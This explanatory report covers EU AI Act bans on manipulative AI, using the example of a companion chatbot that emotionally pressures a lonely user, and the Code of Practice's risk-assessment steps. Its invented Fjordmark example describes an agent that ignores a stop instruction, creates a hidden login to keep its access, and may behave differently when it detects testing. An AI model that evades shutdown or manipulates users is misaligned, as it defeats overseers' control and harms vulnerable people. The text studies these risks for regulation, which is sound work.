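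Staying up for 40 minutes is not significant harm, but five months of lost sleep and shrinking friendships might be, since the European Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly. His case falls between the guidelines' two examples of companion apps. He is worse off than a user who merely finds the app engaging, but not nearly as badly off as one who becomes suicidal.

The man may have slept badly and withdrawn from his friends because of his divorce rather than the app, and the ban does not apply to harm from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The case is arguable, but the authority could easily lose it.

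The case would be much stronger if the user were 15, because the exploitation ban would then apply and the authority would not need to show that the chatbot impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission specifically mentions human-like systems that foster unhealthy emotional attachment in children, and recommends a precautionary approach to vulnerable groups where the evidence is uncertain.

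### Proving causation and significant harm

The company may have better evidence about the farewell messages than any outside expert could produce. App developers routinely show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Suppose the company showed the messages to 100,000 users and withheld them from another 100,000. After five months, 2,000 people in the first group had severe sleep problems, compared with 1,800 in the second.

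The messages have then probably caused about 200 of the 2,000 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. On these figures alone, the chance that the messages caused the divorced man's sleep problems is about one in ten, so he would probably lose a claim for damages. The ban, however, does not require a named victim, because harm only has to be reasonably likely. An authority could use the comparison to show that the product harms people in general.

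It is unclear whether that would be enough. The messages harm one additional user in 500, and the guidelines give no figure for "reasonably likely". An authority could argue that 200 serious cases are a lot of harm from a few lines of text. The company would reply that 99.8% of its users were not harmed in this way. Experiments on persuasion and companion chatbots can provide some general evidence about how people respond to these messages, but they cannot determine what "reasonably likely" means in law.

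The European Commission puts a lot of weight on whether a company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. In its example of the chatbot that encourages excessive exercise, the ban applies because the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider took no appropriate measures. An authority could therefore ask the companion app's maker whether it tested for dependency, what it found, and whether it changed anything. This may be easier, because the authority can get the answers from documents without diagnosing any individual user.

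Article 5 contains nothing about precautions, so on a literal reading, a company that took every sensible measure could still breach it if its product caused significant harm through manipulation. The idea that good precautions can keep a company outside the ban comes largely from the guidelines, and the Court of Justice may not accept it.

An authority would also need access to the company's data. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so a developer may study manipulative techniques in the laboratory. The exemption doesn't cover testing them on paying customers.

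### Who enforces the bans and what a breach costs

The divorced man's app runs on another company's model, so a national market surveillance authority would normally enforce the bans against it. The AI Office would enforce them instead if the app's maker had also developed the model, or if the companion were part of a very large online platform. The Commission's guidelines predate this division of work and describe enforcement by national authorities.

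Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, including people who have never used the product. If a national case affects other countries, the authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in those countries, and the Commission may have to decide whether the practice is banned. The aim is to stop the same chatbot from being legal in Austria and illegal in Germany.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so the maximum for a companion app with a turnover of €20 million would be €1.4 million. Many companion apps come from small companies, whose maximum fine is usually far below €35 million. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the AI Omnibus extended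 this rule to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps.

### What the Commission's 2026 review found

The European Commission must check every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. It published its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), in May 2026. The review found one likely gap, concerning sexual deepfakes, and very little practical experience with the bans.

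Most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices. They had little evidence to judge it by, because the European Commission consulted them in May and June 2025, a few months after the bans began to apply and more than a year before anyone could enforce them. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the other 90% or so of responses are not good evidence that the list is adequate.

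The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, using a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles from public sources, mainly press reports. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two thirds of those, roughly 750, were relevant to the bans in Article 5. The Commission doesn't say how many of these the bans already covered, because the summaries in the database were often too short to tell. Its examples of covered incidents include live facial recognition and emotion recognition at work, but not manipulation.

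The European Commission concluded that the existing bans may apply to scams if the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the AI system. It plans to watch how member states interpret "significant". Their interpretation could matter a great deal for fraud that takes €80 each from thousands of people.

Respondents to the public consultation repeatedly raised concerns about AI companions and mental support chatbots, and one member state had also raised self-help chatbots. The European Commission believes the two bans may cover the most harmful of these products. Others may count as high-risk if they recognise emotions, and users must in any case be told that they are talking to an AI. The Commission decided to monitor these products and gather evidence before proposing new rules. It took the same position on addictive design and on *dark patterns*, interfaces that trick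 or pressure people into choices. The review doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to justify a change.

### The new ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Commission concluded that neither of the existing bans covered sexual deepfakes. An app that produces a fake nude picture of a woman can harm her terribly without manipulating her into doing anything. The Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close this gap by the time the review came out.

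The AI Omnibus bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence. Cuatrecasas counts these as two new prohibited practices, while the Commission groups them as the ninth ban. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They make the AI Act stricter on this subject, although EDRi argued in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), on behalf of European digital rights groups, that the amending law as a whole weakens the Act.

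The new ban is far easier for a regulator to apply than the ban on manipulation. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider is in breach if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if the design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. An inspector can test this by trying to produce the images under controlled conditions, without having to reconstruct anyone's decision or prove significant harm in each case. A comparable rule for the companion app would ban a specific behaviour, such as emotional pressure when a user tries to leave, without requiring proof that it caused injury.

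### Harmful manipulation in the Code

The Code defines harmful manipulation in the same appendix as loss of control. The definition covers risks from models that enable the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, whether by persuading them, deceiving them or tailoring messages to them. It refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

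Manipulation can count as a systemic risk even if it only changes people's beliefs. If a model could help a government convince millions of foreigners that an election was rigged, its provider must assess that risk even if nobody can point to a harmful decision by any individual voter. To apply the ban in Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to show that the campaign impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's 2026 review found many incidents of political disinformation and concluded that the bans may cover some of them if all their conditions are met.

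The Code also treats persuasion as a possible means of harmful manipulation, whereas lawful persuasion falls outside Article 5. These positions are easier to reconcile because their consequences differ. A breach of Article 5 makes a product illegal, but if a model is found to be very persuasive under the Code, its provider must analyse the risk and, if necessary, reduce it.

The phrase "high-stakes decision-makers" means that manipulation can count as a systemic risk even when it has very few victims. The Code does not list these decision-makers, but a central bank governor or a general would presumably qualify, while the divorced man would not, even if the chatbot harmed him severely.

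| Rule | What it applies to | Whom it protects | What it covers | The lonely adult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems | Anyone | Manipulative techniques that distort a decision and make significant harm likely | Covered, if an authority can prove harm and causation |
| Article 5(1)(b) | AI systems | People vulnerable through age, disability, or social or economic situation | Exploitation that distorts behaviour and makes significant harm likely | Not covered for loneliness alone |
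| The Code | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Not covered as a single case |

The gap in the last row becomes more serious if the same model powers companion apps with 20 million users and tends to pressure all of them to stay. Those users are clearly a large population. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a plan to influence people, and the model may only be repeating the same bad behaviour with each user. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older chatbots could already beg users not to leave.

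A provider could still assess its model's effects on lonely people as a risk to public mental health, which the Code includes in its further examples of possible systemic risks. But the Code leaves this assessment more to the provider's judgement, while it requires providers to assess harmful manipulation. A provider that tests its model only for political persuasion could therefore comply with the mandatory part without learning how the model affects lonely people.

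### Is the ban too narrow, and do other laws fill the gap?

Critics were already calling the manipulation ban too narrow before the Act was adopted. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, a term that critics thought would miss much of what AI could do. Bermúdez, Nyrup, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, proposed a definition meant to address most of these concerns while staying close to the legal text. Zhong (2023), in *Regulating AI*, argued that the draft of Article 5 was unclear and gave inadequate protection. The legislators addressed part of this criticism by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban.

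*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that the law should cover the manipulation of people's preferences as well as their behaviour, but the final text still refers to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, a criterion that the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and difficult to apply. Article 5 does not ban a system that gradually changes someone's political views without leading to a decision that does significant harm.

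The other complaint is that violations of the ban are almost impossible to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and that some of the conditions are highly subjective. The companion case supports this, although the Commission's focus on foreseeable harm and missing precautions gives authorities more to base a case on than the text of the ban alone.

Defenders of a narrow ban can point out that Article 5 was not meant to work alone. The European Commission notes that consumer law does not require significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority would have to show that the farewell messages were likely to distort a consumer's "transactional decision". The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive says this includes the decision to continue using a service, as well as the decision to buy something. The authority could therefore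 build its case on the extra 40 minutes, without proving harm to the man's sleep or friendships.

This reply is convincing for companion apps, but it doesn't help much with political manipulation, because the directive covers only commercial practices towards consumers. The EU's rules on political advertising restrict the use of personal data to target voters, but a chatbot that argues for a party in private conversations may not be placing advertisements.

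Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The farewell messages fit that description fairly well, but the ban applies only to online platforms, which distribute their users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot normally falls outside that definition. The ban also excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers.

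In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under data protection law. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had failed to keep children off the app. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone, so the fine did not establish whether emotional pressure on adult users is legal.

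The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, and in 2025 it consulted the public on topics including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for strong action on addictive design in that law and, separately, for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent. How much the new law would help depends on how specific it is. A general duty to be fair would leave authorities with many of the same arguments about causes and harm. If the law banned emotional pressure on users who are trying to leave, an inspector could test an app by saying goodnight a few hundred times and counting the replies that use such pressure.

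## How a model provider must assess these risks and decide whether they are acceptable

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns the brief duties in Article 55 into a series of steps. The provider writes its rules in advance, looks for risks, gathers evidence, estimates the possible harm, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office. After release, the provider monitors the model and reopens the assessment if something important changes.

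The following example, including its figures and risk tiers, is invented to show how a provider can use a test score to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A provider called Fjordmark wants to release F3, a model for office agents like the one that kept ordering supplies after its manager told it to stop.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's plans for its models | Written rules on tests, risk tiers and safeguards |
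| Risk identification | The four mandatory risks, further examples, past incidents | A list of systemic risks for this model |
| Risk scenarios | Each risk on the list | Chains of events that end in a specified harm |
| Model-independent information | Research, incident databases, forecasts, interviews | Background evidence that shapes the tests |
| Model evaluations | The model, set up to perform at its best | Scores and records of behaviour |
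| Risk modelling | Scenarios and evidence | Pathways from the model to the harm |
| Risk estimation | Pathways and scores | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| Acceptance decision | Estimates, tiers and a safety margin | Release, restrict or hold back |
| Model report | Results and reasons from every step | A justification that the AI Office can examine |
| Monitoring after release | Real use, complaints, incidents | New evidence, and sometimes a new assessment |

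A provider must complete the full cycle before it places a model on the market, and again if its reasons for accepting the risk are seriously undermined. At other times, starting during development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation. These tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards. This leaves a gap in protection against loss of control, because a provider may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it and may run only the lighter tests during that time.

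### The safety framework sets the rules in advance

The provider writes its own framework, which describes the risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, the trigger points for lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in a release. The provider must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before that model's release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

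A risk tier is a level of danger that the provider defines. For the four mandatory risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The provider may add propensities or risk estimates to the definition. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

Fjordmark bases its loss-of-control tiers solely on whether a model can keep its access to a company's computers after an administrator has revoked it.

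| Tier (invented) | Successful attempts in the test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 10% to under 20% | Staff review every case in which an agent ignores a stop instruction |
| 3 | 20% to under 50% | Safeguards must bring the rate below 10% |
| 4 | 50% or more | No release |

Setting the tiers before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad score. Fjordmark could still raise the threshold for tier 3 from 20% to 25% after seeing F3's results, but every update to the framework needs a changelog with the date and the reason. The AI Office could therefore see that Fjordmark had raised the threshold a week after the test.

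The framework must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability, and it may draw on pooled forecasts from several providers. Pooling could correct for one company's optimism about how long it has to prepare, but only if the companies are forecasting the same thing. Each company defines its own tiers, so Fjordmark's tier 3 might correspond to a competitor's tier 2, or to nothing in the competitor's framework. Providers would do better to pool forecasts of when a model will first reach a specific level of ability, such as keeping its access in half of all attempts, and then convert the results into their own tiers.

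### From a list of risks to a chain of events

The provider starts from the four mandatory risks and searches for others, drawing on incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

It then writes scenarios for each risk. Fjordmark's main scenario for loss of control has five steps:

1. A company gives an F3 agent access to its email, purchasing and user accounts.
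2. A manager tells the agent to stop in the middle of a job.
3. The agent gives too much weight to finishing the job and creates a second login for itself.
4. The IT department revokes the first login, and everyone assumes that the agent has stopped.
5. The agent continues for several days, placing orders and changing records, and the same thing happens in many other offices.

Creating a hidden login is a capability, putting the job before the instruction is a propensity, and access to user accounts is an affordance. The scenario needs all three, so Fjordmark could prevent it without changing the model by denying agents access to user accounts. Without a scenario, Fjordmark would have a list of worrying abilities and no way to tell which matter most.

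A manipulation scenario is harder to complete. Suppose a campaign group uses a model to hold three million private conversations with voters in the month before a referendum, adapting its arguments to each person. The provider can test whether the model is persuasive and estimate what the campaign would cost. In the last step, the conversations change enough votes to alter the result, but this leaves almost no trace that anyone could check.

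The Code gives very little guidance on what makes a scenario good. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A provider could write one vague scenario for each risk and argue that this was enough. An inspector could reasonably reply that a scenario is too vague if nobody can tell from it which test to run.

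### Gathering evidence

Providers must also collect *model-independent information*, which is evidence that doesn't concern the particular model. The Code suggests literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or ordinary people. Providers must use the results when designing their tests. Fjordmark interviews IT administrators and learns that small companies often revoke one login and forget the others, so it sets up its simulated offices the same way.

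The provider then evaluates the model itself. The Code accepts many methods, including question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, simulations, adversarial testing, and studies of how much a model improves people's performance. It also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a script, because scripted tests can only find problems that someone anticipated.

Fjordmark runs two tests. The first measures F3's capability to keep its access. Testers instruct it to do so in 200 simulated offices, and it succeeds in 22 (11%). The second measures its propensity to try this when no one has asked it to. F3 does 10,000 ordinary office jobs, receives a stop instruction partway through each, and tries to keep its access three times (0.03%).

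Neither result is much use alone. A model that can evade an administrator but never tries may be safe only until somebody tells it to try. If a model often tries but always fails, it may succeed after its next upgrade.

### What counts as a good evaluation

For the full assessment, evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three requirements. *Internal validity* means the result is accurate within the test, with a large enough sample and no test questions in the training data. *External validity* means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. *Reproducibility* means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

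External validity is probably the hardest of these to achieve for loss of control. A simulated office has fewer users, tidier records and no real money, and F3 may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. The Code suggests that providers document how the test differs from the real world. An inspector can then at least see where the result may not hold, though not how far off it may be.

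Testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation to bring out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training, and they must minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Their effort must at least match that of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and the test setup must match the products in which customers are likely to use it.

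Fjordmark's first capability test used F3 with basic tools. When the testers add the software that customers would use and let F3 work for longer, it succeeds in 34 of 200 offices, or 17%. The same model's score has risen by half. Someone comparing F3's 17% with an 11% score for another company's model would need to know how hard each company had tried to get its model to succeed.

The people who run the tests need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used evaluation method that the person developed, and three years of relevant work. Teams must also get:

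- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- enough time, with 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support to repeat tests and fix bugs that would lower the score

A regulator can check whether these standards were met more easily than whether the results are correct. An inspector who cannot judge whether 17% is right can still find out that the team had six days and never saw the version without safeguards. There is good reason to distrust a reassuring result that fails several of the standards, although meeting them all doesn't make a result correct.

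### When outside evaluators must take part

In addition to the provider's own tests, the Code requires qualified independent evaluators from outside the company to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. These evaluators must have adequate access, information and time.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't add materially to the risk. There must also be no other known reason to think the new model is materially riskier. This saves a lot of duplicated work on minor updates. However, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its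 risks unacceptable, even if it never went through a full assessment under the Code.

The other exception applies when the provider looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can still release the model, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Providers could fail to appoint an evaluator quite often because few organisations have the skills and security to test the most advanced models. This is particularly likely for manipulation, where a good test may require experiments with hundreds of people.

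Independence could also be difficult to judge. Evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. A testing company that earns 60% of its income from Fjordmark arguably fails the financial condition, but the Code does not specify a percentage.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

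### From test scores to an estimate of harm

In risk modelling, Fjordmark sets out how the scenario could lead to harm, including what must happen at each step, how often it might happen, and what could interrupt it. In risk estimation, it then estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

Fjordmark expects 400,000 offices to use F3 and each to give about 50 stop instructions a year, or 20 million in total. If F3 tries to keep its access after 0.03% of these instructions, it will make 6,000 attempts a year. If 17% of those succeed, 1,020 offices a year will lose control of an agent for several days. At an average cost of €50,000 per office, the damage comes to €51 million a year.

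The calculation is less precise than it looks. With only three attempts in 10,000 jobs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.09%, so the number of affected offices could be anywhere from 200 to 3,000. The 17% success rate comes from tests in which F3 was instructed to try, so spontaneous attempts may succeed less often.

An annual average also does not show the worst case. All the offices run the same model, so a faulty update could make the behaviour 100 times more common in all of them overnight. In a single week, 400,000 stop instructions would then lead to 12,000 attempts and about 2,000 successes, costing roughly €100 million. Fjordmark has no data to calculate the probability of such an update, so its rating of "unlikely" is a judgement.

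Under the Code, providers may express their risk estimates as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision

F3's score of 17% puts it in tier 2. But the Code requires a safety margin, so Fjordmark must not compare the raw score with the threshold. The margin must allow for the chance that the model improves after the test, that the testers did not bring out its full ability, and that safeguards fail. Its width must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

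Fjordmark chooses to add five percentage points, which raises the result from 17% to 22%. This moves F3 into tier 3, so the company cannot release it without stronger safeguards. If Fjordmark had chosen two points, the same evidence would have given a result of 19%, and the company could have sold F3 under the tier 2 rules. The difference in outcome comes entirely from the number the provider chose.

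Even five points is not a wide margin. F3 succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts, so its true success rate in this test could plausibly be from 12% to 23%. The uncertainty from chance alone takes up the whole margin, leaving no room for later improvements or weak elicitation. An inspector without special knowledge of AI could spot this and ask Fjordmark to run more tests or widen the margin.

If a risk is not acceptable, the provider must take appropriate measures before going ahead. It can hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then it must assess the risk again. Fjordmark makes every login expire after 15 minutes unless a separate service, which F3 cannot reach, renews it. In a new round of 200 tests, F3 keeps its access in six, or 3%. With the margin added, the rate is 8%, which is below the 10% that Fjordmark's framework allows.

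F3 is as capable as before and remains in tier 3. The safeguard protects only the offices that use the login service, so Fjordmark releases F3 in its own office product and refuses to supply it to customers who would connect it to their systems without that service. Fjordmark must also show that the overall systemic risk is acceptable, including the risks of manipulation, cyber offence and weapons. The Code does not explain how to add these risks together.

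### What the AI Office receives, and when

The provider sends its conclusions to the AI Office in a *model report*. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. It must also include the risk estimates, all relevant test results, the methods behind them, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

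For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In Fjordmark's test of 10,000 jobs, five random samples would almost certainly miss all three of the attempts to keep access. The Code deals with this by also requiring any specific records that are important for understanding the risk. The AI Office can also ask for more random samples, and would have good reason to if it had received only five uneventful records.

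The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. A provider must submit its report by the time the model goes on the market, but it may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and submits an interim report without delay. The Office may therefore read about a risk when millions of people are already using the model. Providers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public receives even less information. Some companies have been more open about their approach. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety work fits the Code.

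After release, the provider must monitor how the model behaves, using methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving logs. This monitoring must cover the provider's own products that contain the model. Fjordmark's logs of the first two million stop instructions show 2,400 attempts by F3 to keep its access, a rate of 0.12%. This is four times the rate in the test, a difference that chance could not easily explain. The rate may be higher because real offices are messier than the simulated ones, or because F3 detected that it was being tested.

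Fjordmark had stated in its report that its justification would fail if the rate rose above 0.1%, so it must now update the report and repeat the full assessment. Even without such a result, a provider must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

This is the strongest part of the cycle because it compares a prediction with what happened. But it works only for small, frequent failures that can be counted. A provider cannot wait for the first permanent loss of control to check its estimate of that risk.

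### Who inside the company is responsible

Somebody at Fjordmark had to choose between a margin of two points and one of five, and the head of product would probably have preferred two. The Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities:

- oversight, normally by a committee of the board
- ownership, meaning the day-to-day management of the risks, by executives who run research or products
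- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, by internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones, who report to the board on whether the process works

A provider that follows the Code's model arrangement is presumed to meet this requirement. Under that arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run research or product development. Fjordmark's chief risk officer could therefore object to the narrower margin without worrying about missing a sales target of her own. The Code also requires adequate staff, money and computing power for these roles, and a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk.

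The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret these requirements and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. The study analyses the Code's wording, context and purpose, notes where the requirements reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to give recommendations and a detailed checklist.

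A checklist suits a regulator because organisation charts and meeting minutes are much easier to obtain than a reliable test for loss of control. These documents can show that the chief risk officer had the authority to object and that the board heard her, but not whether the test was well designed, since a well-run committee can still approve a bad one.

### The Signatory Taskforce and competitive pressure

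Companies that sign the Code need some common understanding of words such as "appropriate". According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently.

The CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways for risk assessments to use information about how people use released models. This could help particularly with manipulation, because a laboratory test may not reliably predict what happens over months of real conversations.

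The meeting also discussed *marginal-risk clauses*, which some safety frameworks include for cases where a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The provider may then argue that its own model adds little to an existing danger. According to one CADE Project summary, the clauses cover decisions to advance a model's capabilities, while another, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, refers to changes in the provider's safety approach. In both accounts, the AI Office insisted that providers use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

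The argument behind such clauses has some force for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model with the same ability may not change much. The argument is far weaker for loss of control, because a second model that nobody can reliably shut down adds to the risk from the first. For manipulation, the argument's strength depends on the scenario. A campaign may need only one persuasive model, but a companion app that pressures lonely people does additional harm to its own users.

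Marginal-risk clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Code's acceptance rule, which concerns the risks from the provider's own model. If Fjordmark could raise its tier 3 threshold whenever a competitor released a riskier model, the least careful company in the market would set the standard for all the others.

### No official method for calculating risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating it anywhere from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. They write mainly about AI systems, but the Code refers to the same definition, so the lack of a specific method affects models too.

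Even the word "combination" is ambiguous. Suppose one risk has a 1 in 10 chance of causing €10 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €10 billion. Multiplying probability by severity gives €1 million for both. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to the risks of AI systems, which would presumably treat the second risk as more serious. The choice of method could determine the result of an assessment of loss of control, where the worst outcomes are very unlikely and very bad.

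Probabilities also cause trouble because people may disagree about which event a probability describes, as Gasiola and colleagues show with a weather forecaster's 40% chance of rain. Fjordmark could truthfully report that F3 tries to keep its access in 0.03% of cases, that about 1.5% of offices will see at least one attempt each year, or that an attempt somewhere in Europe is practically certain. All three statements follow from the same test, and a company that wants to reassure people will choose the first.

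Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the danger that providers who choose the risk assessment method, or decide how to apply it, may arrive at whatever result brings them lighter obligations. Providers could do this in several ways under the Code, because they set the tiers, the margin and the level of detail in the scenarios. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly warn that wide discretion for providers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

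The main argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them. Fjordmark predicted 0.03%, and everyone could see that it was wrong by a factor of four. If the company had written "unlikely", it could have kept claiming to be right. A provider that gives a number also has to state its assumptions, so an inspector who thinks that 800,000 offices will use F3 can double the figure and see whether the conclusion changes.

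Numerical estimates are hardest to justify where there is no data to base them on. No company has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the probability of a permanent loss of control, and an invented percentage may look more scientific than an admission that the probability is unknown. Fundamental rights are difficult to quantify for a different reason. Gasiola and colleagues report that some legal scholars consider it inherently contradictory to measure the value of a right. It is hard to say, for example, what it would mean for a manipulated referendum to cost €300 million.

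Gasiola and colleagues think numerical estimates of risk are compatible with protecting rights. They read the Act as weighing possible harm to rights against an AI system's legitimate purposes, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. Estimates can inform both judgements without replacing them. They also regard the choice of method as political, which is a good reason not to leave it to the companies.

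A sensible compromise would be to require numbers for whatever a provider can measure, such as success rates, sample sizes, users and the time it takes to stop an agent, and to accept written descriptions for the rest. If the AI Office asked every provider to report these in the same format, it could compare companies even if their tiers differ, and see which parts of each assessment rest on measurement and which on judgement.

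### Legal limits on the provider's choices

Providers are not completely free to choose, because the Code's recitals contain three principles that restrict them.

*Proportionality* means that the depth of an assessment should match the risk. Fjordmark may spend less effort on a minor update than on F3, but it cannot use a quick check for a model that may be in tier 3. The principle is slightly circular, since a provider needs a rough idea of the risk before deciding how thoroughly to assess it. A company that cites proportionality to justify a short assessment should therefore at least have evidence from its lighter tests.

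Under the *precautionary principle*, Fjordmark cannot treat a lack of evidence about a faulty update as evidence that one won't happen. The principle would also support an objection to a safety margin of two points on a test with only 200 attempts. It does not determine whether the margin should be five points or ten.

The *state of the art* is the most specific of the three. The Code defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. Evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must reach at least this level. A provider may express its final estimate as "moderate", but it must use state-of-the-art methods to reach that estimate. If researchers develop a better way to estimate the risk of losing control, a provider cannot ignore it just because none of its competitors use it.

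A provider must also record why it chose its method and give the AI Office those reasons on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Fjordmark would have to explain in writing why it chose a margin of five points. If it simply called the margin "appropriate", the Office would have good reason to ask again.

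## Testing AI models for loss-of-control risk

Fjordmark's capability test and propensity test of F3 both have real counterparts. Capability tests are most reassuring when a model fails them. An agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't evade an IT department for several days, however badly misaligned it is. But the best models now pass so many of these tests that this argument has become much weaker. Assessors therefore must rely more on propensity tests, on analysis of the people and software around the model, and on what the companies tell them.

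### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known capability test comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models and has a contract with the Commission. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed:

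success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, and METR chooses a and b to fit the agent's results. The model's *50% time horizon* is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which the probability is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

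In January 2026 one of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. In the same month METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. But by May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because a model that solves nearly every task fails too few to show where its limit is.

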